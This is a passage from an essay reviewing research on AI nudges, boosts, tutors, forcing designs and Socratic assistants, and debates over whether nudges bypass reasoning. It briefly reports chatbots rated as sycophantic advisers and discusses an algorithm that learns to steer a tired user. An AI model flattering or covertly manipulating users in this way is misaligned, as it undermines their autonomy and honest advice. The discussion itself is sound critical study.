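Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López try to fill this gap by adding nudges to the assistant. They regard a nudge as manipulative if it serves values that aren't the user's, works covertly, or is hard to resist. They would let the assistant, for example, stress how reliable a source is when a user refuses to consider it, or use a traffic light to show whether the user is in a fit state to decide. An attentive user could work out what these nudges are for in time to resist them. They rule out subtly wording questions to push people towards doubt, even though encouraging doubt is part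 of the assistant's job, because users would notice too late, if at all.

The nudges meant to increase motivation are more troubling. One reminds users of commitments they have made, relying on their wish to be consistent. "You said in March that you wanted to walk" seems fair, but it is close to telling Mara that she is about to let herself down again. Another misleads users by telling them how they compare with other people only when the comparison is flattering. Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López admit that some people would find such nudges harder to resist than others, and say that designers should study each user's psychology first. But that information could also be used to identify the pressures Mara can't resist.

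### When there is no time to talk

Some decisions can't wait for a conversation. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 83 metres in the six seconds before the EU's distraction warning sounds, so the car should warn the driver rather than ask him what he means by "careful". There is also no time to reason with the would-be murderer whom Persson and Savulescu's God Machine would stop.

Lara asks whether AI could achieve the same good as biological moral enhancement without any loss of autonomy, but doesn't assess whether that good could outweigh some loss. A Socratic assistant can't achieve the same good where dialogue is too slow, so Lara's case leaves open whether a faster kind of steering would be justified there.

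People could sometimes deal with this by reasoning in advance. On a quiet Sunday, a Socratic assistant could ask Mara whether she wants her app to move the taxi button on evenings when she is tired, and what should count as an exception. If she agreed, moving the button would no longer be a trick by the company. It would still work on Thursday by making the taxi less convenient, without prompting her to think again.

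## Designs that prompt or train thinking, and how they performed

*Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) counts self-nudging as a boost, an intervention that builds people's competence to decide instead of steering a particular decision. For example, Mara nudges herself if she decides on a Sunday that her app should hide the taxi button on evenings when she is tired. Researchers have also built tutors that teach planning, interfaces that hold back the machine's answer, and prompts that criticise it. Trials of these tools have had more modest results than the philosophical case for them might suggest.

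Some trials measure whether people decide better while using a tool, and a few measure whether they keep any skill after they stop using it. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, reports that students who programmed with ChatGPT performed better but retained less. Tools that make people think also take time and can annoy them, which matters if people can easily switch to a tool that just gives the answer.

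### Boosts

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff described boosting as an alternative to nudging in 2017. A nudge can change what people do without their noticing, but a boost needs their attention and cooperation. Its purpose therefore has to be open, and people who don't share it can decline to take part.

One well-known boost helps people work with probabilities. Suppose a patient walks into a clinic with a high fever, chills and skin lesions. Of the clinic's walk-in patients, 10% have sepsis. These symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. Most people find it hard to get from these percentages to the chance that this patient has sepsis, but it becomes easy if they imagine 100 patients:

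- 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them have the symptoms.
- 90 don't have sepsis, and 9 of them have the symptoms.
- So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms have sepsis, or 47%.

A health authority that presents its figures this way gives people a short-term boost, which helps them with the current decision. Teaching them to convert the percentages themselves is a long-term boost.

Herzog and Hertwig think boosts are feasible because people reason better than the case for nudging suggests. Much of the evidence for human bias comes from written scenarios that gave people no practice or feedback. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s often provided both, and psychologists of the time concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians.

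According to Herzog and Hertwig, behaviour reverts when a nudge ends, whereas the effects of a successful long-term boost "should persist". This is an expectation that researchers have to check for each boost. One encouraging case they cite is a short course, which didn't involve AI, that taught schoolchildren to plan for obstacles. It improved the children's self-regulation and reading, and narrowed the gap in later enrolment between richer and poorer children, so some of the benefit must have outlasted the lessons.

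The phone app one sec helps people nudge themselves. Users list the apps they want to use less, and whenever they open one, they have to wait a few seconds and confirm that they want to continue. After six weeks, they were opening those apps 57% less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media. The effect is large for so little annoyance, but these people still had one sec installed, so the result doesn't show that they had become better at resisting temptation.

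Mara could try a boost that needs no software, such as saving an audiobook for the walk home, but she would have to want to do it. Herzog and Hertwig accept that boosts work only for people with the ability and motivation to use them, which could widen inequality. They also want regulation, so that individuals aren't left to cope alone with products that companies have designed to exploit them.

### Tutors that teach a strategy

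Falk Lieder and colleagues use AI both to find good decision strategies and to teach them. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a training game in which players move a spider three steps through a web and win or lose money at each step. They can win or lose at most $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third. Players can click on a place to see its value, but each click costs $1. The software calculates that the best strategy is to look at the end points first and, if one of them is worth $48, to go straight there.

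The tutor judges how players search, and not just where they end up. For each click it calculates a loss:

loss = value of the best available click − value of the click the player made

A click's value includes how much it should improve the final decision, minus the cost of looking. After a poor click, the tutor highlights better ones and makes the player wait for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. A player who moves without looking at anything has to wait 42 seconds.

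In the first experiment, all 151 people then played without feedback. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is the best possible, the tutored group scored 94 and people who had only practised scored 77. Telling people which way they should have moved didn't help. In another experiment, 297 people trained and 248 came back at least a day later for a harder game about flight routes. The tutored group scored 81, and those who had practised without feedback scored 58. This is good evidence that people can keep a skill after AI tutoring ends, at least for a day.

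The skill carried over poorly to a task that looked different. Players had to plan a cheap road trip ending in a city with an airport, and the best approach was again to start from the end, by checking hotel prices in the airport cities. Tutored people scored 52, compared with 44 for those who had only practised. The tutored group checked an airport hotel first on 46% of trips and the practice group on 39%, although almost all the tutored people had learned to plan backwards in the game. Callaway and colleagues expect the effect in real life to be even smaller, because people took this test straight after training and the researchers had prompted them to think about how the lesson might apply to a road trip.

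They also found that people kept using the strategy in settings where it wasn't especially effective. They think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

Complicated strategies are harder to teach. In a version of the web game with no simple best rule, tutoring raised use of a near-optimal strategy from 0.6% to only 16.8%. *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) reports a similar result for a tutor that taught people to choose between projects by consulting experts. The tutored group did better overall than the others, but followed the hardest part of the strategy in just 11% of test trials, versus 7% for people without a tutor.

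The waiting penalties seem to matter. In an experiment with 417 people, penalties and advice together raised scores from 76 to 88, but neither had a significant effect alone. However, *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) calls the penalty "slightly frustrating" and cites an earlier experiment in which video demonstrations of the best strategy taught people just as well. A tutor may therefore work without the penalties.

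Since skills transfer poorly, Callaway and colleagues suggest training people on the real task. Recruitment software, for example, could give feedback when a recruiter looks at an applicant's gender before their qualifications. That might work better than a game, but the software would monitor people at work and penalise them for what they did, which would make it a steering system.

### Answering before the machine does

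People often accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong and they would have done better alone. One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement as a person makes a decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

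| | No AI | AI suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Got the whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they didn't improve decisions overall, perhaps because people also turned down some good advice. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than either group. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

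Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the designs raised the share of completely right answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. The experiment didn't test whether anyone had learned to choose better without help.

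Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) later tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with an AI (one group had no AI), then another five alone. An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive one explained why that choice was better than the one a typical person would make. For example, someone who would have picked pilates for weight loss might learn why running suits that goal better.

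On the final questions, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% after ordinary explanations and 32% with no AI. Another group had to answer first and then saw an explanation that compared the AI's choice with their own. They got 43% right, which was not significantly better than the group with ordinary explanations.

Answering first didn't protect people from bad advice in this study. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw ordinary explanations. The researchers suspect that the explanations shown to people who answered first were more persuasive because they addressed each person's own answer and argued that the AI's was better. A Socratic assistant may have the same problem, since it also examines what users have just said. Criticism tailored to someone's reasoning may be good at changing their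 mind even when the criticism is wrong.

The people who answered first also felt less competent and less free. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a company can't tell whether its tool teaches anything by asking users how capable it makes them feel.

Other results on forcing designs are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing designs may have made people more likely to accept the machine's recommendations, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which compares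 such designs for AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental effort, worsen their performance or reduce their trust.

### Questions and short critiques

An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Danry and colleagues (2023) found people judged logic better when the AI asked them questions than when it stated its explanation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the method of Lara's Socratic assistant. It supports the idea that questions help people with the argument in front of them, but not the further claim that people go on to question arguments by themselves.

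Drosos and colleagues tested "provocations", which are critiques, at most two sentences long, attached to an AI's suggestions. Their software helps people make shortlists by suggesting factors for ranking the options. If it suggested ranking job applicants by years of experience, for instance, a provocation might warn that this would count against people who had taken time off to raise children. The user can then keep, change or drop the factor.

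Twenty-four people made shortlists, some with provocations (critiques of the AI's suggestions) and some without. The provocations could get people to think critically about both the suggestions and their own approach. How people responded depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the critique, and whether they felt responsible for the result. The researchers mainly wanted to understand what provocations are like to use, and they discuss how hard it is to quantify their effect. Such a small study can't show how often provocations help, or whether they improved the shortlists.

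The idea came partly from research in schools. Gavriel Salomon found that a computer program that regularly asked pupils questions about what they were reading produced a lasting improvement in their comprehension. This makes it more plausible that prompts can build a skill. But the pupils were there to practise reading, while office workers may just want to finish their shortlist.

In *AI as Extraherics*, Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024) propose the name "extraheric AI" (from the Latin for "draw out") for systems that develop people's thinking while they work on a task. They reviewed 50 papers on prototypes and found eight strategies. One is nudging, by which they mean showing information that might persuade users in a particular direction. Its inclusion suggests that designers who want people to think for themselves may still steer their thinking.

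### Choosing between fast and slow nudges

Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, propose software that decides how much thinking to ask of people. It has three kinds of nudge:

- **Fast.** The machine shows its recommendation at once, relying on people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.
- **Slow.** The person answers first, then sees the recommendation and compares the two.
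- **Reflective.** The person answers first, and the machine asks whether they would like to see its recommendation. This should make them consider how confident they are.

In an online shop, a fast nudge would put a product in the customer's basket. A slow one would suggest an alternative to the product she had put there, and a reflective one would ask whether she wanted to see any alternatives. The person or the machine can also make the whole decision alone.

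The software chooses between a fast nudge and its other options based on how confident the machine is, whether people or machines have done better on similar problems, and which values its designers have set for it. If those values are good decisions, human agency and the development of human skill, it uses a fast nudge only when the machine is very confident and has the better record.

The paper sets out a design and a list of research questions. The meal experiment gives some idea of how the design's parts might perform, because the slow nudge is the same as answering first, and the reflective nudge resembles the button that reveals the AI's suggestion. Answering first and the button worked about equally well in that experiment, so it isn't clear that choosing carefully between the two nudges would achieve much.

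The rule for fast nudges also conflicts with the aim of developing skill, because it discourages people from reasoning on the tasks they are worst at, where they probably have the most to learn. Contrastive explanations may work better in these cases. In the exercise experiment, people who immediately saw the AI's recommendation with a contrastive explanation learned more than those given an ordinary explanation, and their decisions were about as accurate.

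### Language models as moral assistants

Anyone can now ask a language model to act as Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test how well models might do this. It assesses a model's reasoning, whereas most earlier tests checked only whether the model reached an acceptable verdict. Given a dilemma, the model has to work out what general values such as loyalty or fairness require in that situation, then compare the likely consequences of each option with those requirements.

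The models' results varied a lot. They were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits a case rather than deducing what follows from a rule. The test covered only open models available in 2025, and current models may well do better. But even a model that reasons perfectly about a dilemma may not improve the reasoning of the person who asked.

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, rated how five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, treat the person they are advising. Each model played four characters: a Socratic questioner, a comforting guardian angel, a rational counsellor and a wise "virtue exemplar" who combines the other three. In each role, the models discussed six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. The researchers scored the 360 replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's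 autonomy and willingness to challenge the user's assumptions.

The researchers conclude that the virtue exemplar did best overall, but this depends on how they combined the scores. The Socratic questioner had the highest average, 5.95, and the virtue exemplar came third with 5.64. The exemplar ranked first only when the researchers multiplied each average by a measure of how even the six scores were. Two of the qualities, recognising emotions and building a relationship, also rose and fell almost together, so warmth was in effect counted twice. Lara, who wanted an assistant that users wouldn't grow attached to, would object to that.

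The researchers also scripted the user's side of every conversation, so the scores measure how well the models imitated a good adviser, but not whether anyone would have thought more clearly after talking to them.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), real people made a decision about a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

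This is disappointing for anyone who hoped AI advice would make people more generous. It is less clear what Lara should conclude from it, because a Socratic assistant is supposed to leave the decision to the user, and people might give the same amount as before for better reasons. Researchers would have to examine those reasons, and then test how the same people handle a new dilemma alone, to find out whether this happened.

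### What remains without the tool

The table compares the designs on decisions, lasting skill and the burden on users. A dash means the research described above gives no result.

| Design | Decisions with the tool | Skill without it | Time and annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-imposed pause (one sec) | Opened chosen apps 57% less | – | A few seconds each time; users were more satisfied |
| Strategy tutor | – | Strong a day later in a similar game; weak in an unlike task | Waiting penalties during training |
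| Forcing designs | Less bad advice followed; no better overall | – | Users found them more complex |
| Contrastive explanations | As accurate as with ordinary explanations | Better straight afterwards | Users felt freer than with ordinary explanations |
| Answering first, then a contrastive explanation | As accurate as with ordinary explanations | No clear gain over ordinary explanations | Users felt less competent and less free |
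| Explanations as questions | Better judgements of logic | – | – |
| Provocations | Some signs of more critical thinking | – | Depends on the task and the user |
| Talking to a chatbot about a donation | No change in donations | – | Users rated it above human advice |

None of the AI tools in the table has a measured effect on skill beyond about a day. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes improving the decisions of "millions of people" as a possibility for future work. Wu and colleagues want an assistant to bring about moral growth, and Yatani and colleagues expect extraheric AI to bring lasting improvement in thinking, but both are still hopes.

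Research on generative AI generally has the same gap. Most studies listed in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) measured outcomes immediately or at the end of a session. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) calls for research on long-term effects, because a tool can improve people's work while disrupting the effort that makes learning last.

Even if an AI tool is always available, people need some skill of their own to notice when its advice is bad. They may also lose access to the tool, since companies change and withdraw their products. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accountants had relied on software for years to manage a company's fixed assets, and discovered how much skill they had lost only when the software was discontinued.

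The company behind Mara's app could run a fairer test than most of these studies. It could randomly give some users the question about their plan (Version D) and others the buried taxi button (Version A), then switch off both for a month. If the question had taught people anything about keeping to their plans, the first group should walk home more often that month.

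## Do nudges bypass reasoning?

When Mara is tired, she may walk home because the app moved the taxi button and she couldn't find it, or because the app asked about her plan and she decided to stick to it. Critics of nudging think the decision is hers only if the app asks. They think moving the button bypasses her reasoning, so the walk is more the app's doing than hers.

### What the bypass claim says

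The claim that nudges undermine autonomy by bypassing reasoning rests on three premises: nudges change behaviour through automatic processing, which is fast, effortless and mostly unconscious; automatic processing doesn't weigh reasons; and people govern themselves only to the extent that they act on reasons. If all three are true, a nudged act isn't fully the person's own, even if she benefits from it and could easily have done something else.

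*Nudge and the manipulation of choice* sorts nudges into four types by whether they work through automatic or reflective thinking and whether they are transparent. The claim that nudges bypass reasoning is about the automatic types, such as defaults and prominent placement, not reminders or nutrition labels.

Many defenders of nudging accept the premises. Thaler and Sunstein call people "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers" and defend nudging on the grounds that some choice architecture is unavoidable. Ganapini and colleagues also think that nudges aimed at fast thinking make people more passive.

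In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguishes two charges that critics often confuse. A nudge harnesses irrationality if it works through an irrational process, and it subverts rationality if it leaves people less rational than they would have been. A shop that puts fruit where the crisps used to be may harness an irrational habit, but it doesn't make its customers any less rational, because they were already buying whatever caught their eye.

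### Levy's reply

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that both sides are wrong, because most nudges work by giving people reasons. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A mental process counts as reasoning because of its function, and it need not be conscious. Its function must be to respond to reasons, making people more or less inclined to do or believe something according to how strong the reasons are.
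2. Automatic processes can do this well. In one study, expert handball players chose worse moves when they had more time to think.
3. People tend to treat a default or a prominent option as a recommendation.
4. A recommendation is evidence that an option is good, and it is rational to act on evidence.
5. So people who go along with a default are usually responding to a reason, whether or not they notice it.

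One of Levy's examples is an experiment with lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% of the doctors ordered one. When the researchers added that another doctor had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers called this a bias, because only the patient's symptoms should matter. Levy replies that a colleague's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs.

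Tired or distracted people rely more on mental shortcuts, which seems to support the critics. But Levy points out that it makes sense to rely on advice when you can't work something out yourself. Critics also object that automatic reactions persist when people know better, as with a visual illusion. Levy answers that the appeal of a conscious argument can be just as persistent. Most people can't refute a well-prepared climate sceptic, and they may still find the argument compelling even though they know its conclusion is false.

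Levy accepts that nudges can go wrong. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a few extra votes, although their position usually depends on the alphabet or a lottery. He thinks voters' minds treat the order as a recommendation when it isn't one. A badly chosen default also gives people a bad reason, as a lie does. It can undermine their autonomy, but it doesn't bypass their reasoning. He concludes that people who refuse to fix bad defaults are the ones threatening autonomy.

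### Recommendations that nobody made

Douglas objects that seeing a recommendation isn't the same as recognising one. To recognise recommendations, people have to be sensitive to whether anyone is making one. He imagines someone who finds a receipt on the pavement and assumes that a stranger dropped it to recommend the shop. She would be wrong to assume this even on the rare occasion when it was true, because she would have assumed the same about any receipt.

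Shoppers don't seem to be sensitive to a shop's reasons for placing food where it does. A shop may put salads at eye level because it thinks they are good for people, or because they are easier to restock there, and customers respond to the position either way. In one experiment Douglas cites, only 3 of 91 people correctly identified a nudge that changed where food was placed. The nudge worked equally well when the experimenters explained why they had moved the food. If customers had been responding to a recommendation, one would expect the explanation to increase the effect by making the recommendation clearer.

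This is a serious problem for Levy when the designer has no view about what is good for the chooser. A landlord may set a default to earn money, and a learning algorithm may set one because it increases a score. Levy can say that the chooser's mind is working properly but has received bad information. But if misleading defaults are common, it is hard to see why following defaults should count as responding well to evidence. In an earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy says that a process belongs to reasoning when it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". Whether following defaults passes this test depends on who sets them.

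Douglas suggests that Levy could better defend nudges by arguing that people may filter them, perhaps unconsciously, and yield only when they have reason to. But he knows of no evidence that people typically do this. He also worries that such defences apply too widely. Suppose prisoners have been drinking too little, so the prison sprays its cafeteria with a hormone that makes them thirsty. Thirst usually tracks a real need for water, and the prisoners can still decide whether to drink. A defence of nudges that depends on well-functioning mechanisms seems to cover the spray too, yet few people would say that the prison was treating the prisoners as rational.

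### Telling people about the nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If nudges depend on people not noticing them, warning people about them should remove most of their effect.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested this with hypothetical instructions for end-of-life care. The participants, who were mostly well educated, said whether they would want each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube. Some forms had options favouring comfort already ticked, and others had options favouring prolonging life. Some people learned about these defaults before they filled in the form. The others learned afterwards, and everyone then chose again on a form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort.

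| | Default was comfort | Default was prolonging life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warned before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning may have weakened the default, but more than half of the effect remained. This counts against Bovens, but it is also a problem for Levy. Participants learned from the warning that others had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to take the ticked boxes as advice. If defaults worked only as recommendations, the effect should have disappeared.

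Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), found even less effect from disclosure. They offered people free hot chocolate at one university. When a sign explained what the default was meant to do, 90% took whipped cream if it came as standard, compared with 2% if they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. Across four of their other experiments, the default's effect was about as large with disclosure as without.

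Another of their experiments comes close to testing a designer who doesn't have the chooser's interests at heart. The researchers asked 817 people to imagine renting a flat from a landlord who wanted them to choose energy-saving upgrades. His stated motive was either to help the environment or to get a tax break. On average, people kept 11.2 upgrades when the rent included them and chose 5.5 when they had to add them. They chose about one fewer when he wanted the tax break, so they had noticed his motive. But the default was just as effective in that case, even though a sensible person gives less weight to advice from someone with money at stake.

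Steffel and colleagues suggest that a default determines which option people think about first. People then come up with reasons to keep the default and reasons against switching, and these early thoughts count for more than later ones. Knowing about the default doesn't weaken its effect, because people don't know how to correct for it. Asking them to say which option they preferred and why did weaken it, because it made them consider both options together. On this explanation, a default slants people's deliberation rather than bypassing it or supplying evidence, and the slant is harder to notice than either of those.

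Later studies mostly agree that disclosure does little harm to a nudge. Bruns and other colleagues ran three laboratory experiments in 2018 with real donations to an environmental cause, and *Transparency effects on policy compliance* counts theirs among the early studies that found mainly no effect of disclosure. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that transparency made nudges somewhat more effective. This would support Levy's view, since disclosure can turn a hint into an open recommendation. But the benefit disappeared when they included only studies with a no-nudge control group. Also, 88% of the effects came from defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, argues that researchers have tested disclosure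 too poorly to support even the common view that it makes no difference.

The experiments show that defaults can work without secrecy, but they can't establish whether defaults bypass reasoning. A disclosed nudge might still work because people think it is good advice, because they don't care much about the choice, or because they can't resist it even when they try. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge that isn't transparent. The results from Steffel and colleagues suggest that people may fail to resist a nudge even when they know all about it.

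### Are reflective people harder to nudge?

If nudges bypass deliberation, people who deliberate more should be less affected. Some evidence fits this. Ballot order matters most to voters who know little about the candidates, and defaults have larger effects on people of lower socioeconomic status. In the end-of-life experiment, defaults didn't change participants' overall goal, which was comfort for more than three-quarters of them. But defaults had a large effect on that goal in an earlier study of seriously ill patients writing real instructions. Loewenstein and colleagues think their own participants may have had firmer views because they were better educated. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* cites a review that found larger effects for nudges aimed at automatic thinking than for those aimed at reflection.

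Levy can explain most of this just as well, because on his account people who know less have good reason to rely more on what others seem to recommend. Education and knowledge are also poor measures of reflectiveness, since someone can know a lot about politics and still vote in a hurry. A better test would give tired and rested people the same default, and tell some in each group that an expert chose it and others that it was chosen by coin toss. If tired people are sensibly taking advice, they should follow the default more than rested people do when they think an expert chose it, but not when they think it was chosen by coin toss.

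An experiment on AI agents suggests that reflection may not protect against all nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated online grocery store. When the agents reasoned more before choosing, defaults influenced them less, but social nudges influenced them more. The agents aren't people, and the pattern varied between models. But the result makes sense, because shoppers have to stop and think to consider why others are buying a product.

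### Endorsing a choice one never thought about

Even if Levy is wrong about how nudges work, a nudged act might still be the person's own. People brake at red lights and say good morning without deliberating, and few would say that someone else is governing them. Perhaps an act is a person's own if they would endorse it, and what led them to it, if they thought about it. This relaxes Frankfurt's idea of reflective endorsement, which requires the person to have actually reflected.

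The philosopher John Doris proposes that an influence defeats someone's agency if she wouldn't have accepted it as a reason for what she did had she been aware of it at the time. For example, a voter would probably be embarrassed to learn that she had picked a candidate because his name came first on the ballot. Levy distrusts this test because people can be wrong about what counts as a reason.

Another difficulty is that the nudge itself may produce the endorsement. In the end-of-life experiment, people who had learned about the default and could choose again still leaned towards the option ticked on their first form. Some of them would presumably have endorsed the opposite choice with the other form. *Nudging to donate organs* describes two ways to understand people who follow a default because they think it is recommended. They may have no settled preference, in which case their later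 approval shows little. Or they may want whatever the policy-maker recommends, in which case they could sincerely endorse either default.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees with Levy that nudged people can reason well, since many mental shortcuts are good rules that people can drop when they see a better way. But this lets a designer manipulate people by relying on their good sense to lead them towards the designer's own ends.

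Designers also can't assume that people will endorse their steering systems. In *An Empirical Study for the Acceptance of Original Nudges and Hypernudges*, Yamazaki asked 1,192 people recruited in Japan about 16 interventions. Half the participants judged ordinary nudges, and the other half judged versions that used AI and personal data, which were less popular. The participants were reacting to short descriptions, and people might feel differently about an app that had helped them. Approval given in advance, such as Mara's Sunday decision about the taxi button, is better evidence than either a survey or approval given afterwards, because the nudge can't have caused it.

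### Mara's weak moments

The guilt message in Version B works through Mara's reasoning rather than bypassing it. She reads it, thinks about it, and may conclude that taking a taxi would be shameful. The message distorts her view of what is at stake, so Levy would class it with lies and bad arguments, and his defence of good nudges doesn't apply to it.

Version A, the buried taxi button, is closer to the nudges Levy defends. He could say that Mara told the app she wanted to walk, so the button's position is a recommendation based on her own plan. She is right to rely on that recommendation more than usual because she is too tired to think the matter through.

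But suppose an algorithm rewarded for steps decides when to move the button. Its position then depends on what gets Mara to walk, whether or not walking is good for her tonight. Levy's argument also depends on people giving a recommendation roughly the weight it deserves. Mara gives the button more weight when she is tired, and the algorithm has learned to move it on those evenings, although its advice is no better then. Relying on others when she is tired is sensible only if they don't wait until then to influence her.

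Learning from weak moments doesn't always defeat Levy's defence. It depends on what the algorithm learns to predict. Suppose every Sunday Mara told the app which of the week's taxis she regretted, and the algorithm learned to predict her answers. If she usually regretted taxis after short nights but not in heavy rain, and the button moved only on dry evenings after short nights, its position would be good evidence of what she would want on reflection. She might still fail to recognise it as advice, as Douglas would point out. The app could avoid that problem by leaving the button where it was and telling her that she usually regrets taxis on evenings like this.

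## What being watched and steered does to motives

Suppose Mara's app works, and after six months she walks home most evenings. She may now enjoy the walk, want to keep up her record, or just dread the guilt message. Her step count would be the same in each case, but her motive could affect whether she keeps walking without the app. Some philosophers think motives also affect how much credit people deserve, and whether a desire is really their own.

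### How outside control can weaken a motive

A motive is intrinsic if it leads someone to do a thing for its own sake, as when a child draws for fun. Crowding out happens when outside control weakens an intrinsic motive. In a well-known 1973 experiment, researchers offered some children a reward for colouring. When there was no longer a reward, those children coloured less than the others.

One explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their circumstances, so a child who gets a prize for drawing concludes that she draws for the prize. Another, associated with the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is that people need to feel in charge of what they do, and a reward can feel like control. On this view, feedback can also strengthen a motive, provided it shows people they are doing well and doesn't feel like pressure.

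*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of rewards such as money and prizes. Many measured what people chose to do once they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part reduced this free-choice motivation by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Positive feedback increased motivation.

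Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards did minimal harm to intrinsic motivation and that this harm hardly mattered for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. However, the two sides agree on a good deal. In later work, Cameron and Pierce still found harm when people already liked the activity, expected a tangible reward, and got it largely regardless of how well they did. They also found that praise helped, and that rewards made people more willing to return to dull tasks. The main remaining disagreement is about rewards for doing well, which Cameron and Pierce found harmless or even helpful.

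Mara's app doesn't pay her, so this research applies to it only indirectly. If she never liked walking, the app has little intrinsic motive to crowd out. If she did, the effect depends largely on how the messages feel to her. "You have walked three times this week" gives her information about her progress, whereas the guilt message puts her under pressure.

### Counting steps and pages

Steering systems have to measure what people do, and they often show people the results. Etkin (2016), in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, tested whether a count alone, without any reward or target, could spoil an activity. In the first of six experiments, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who saw a running total coloured more shapes than the others (8.7 on average, compared with 6.9), but they used fewer colours, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative.

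The table shows how much people said they enjoyed the activity, on a scale from 1 to 7, in five of the experiments.

| Activity | Without a count | With a count |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 5.13 | 4.63 |
| Walking, for students who chose to wear a pedometer | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| Walking, for students who could look at the pedometer or not | 5.21 | 4.43 |
| Reading, for adults online | 5.64 | 5.27 |
| Reading, for students who could look at the page count or not | 5.37 | 4.68 |

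The gaps for colouring and for online reading narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a repeat of the colouring experiment with 160 people met it. In that repeat, the people who weren't shown a count saw a random letter after each shape, so interruption alone doesn't explain the result.

Tracking made walking less enjoyable even for people who chose it. All but four of the students whom Etkin offered a pedometer took one. In a separate survey, 88% of respondents wanted their steps counted, and on average they expected this to make walking more enjoyable. If people can't foresee that tracking will reduce their enjoyment, their willingness to use a tracker is weak evidence that it is good for them.

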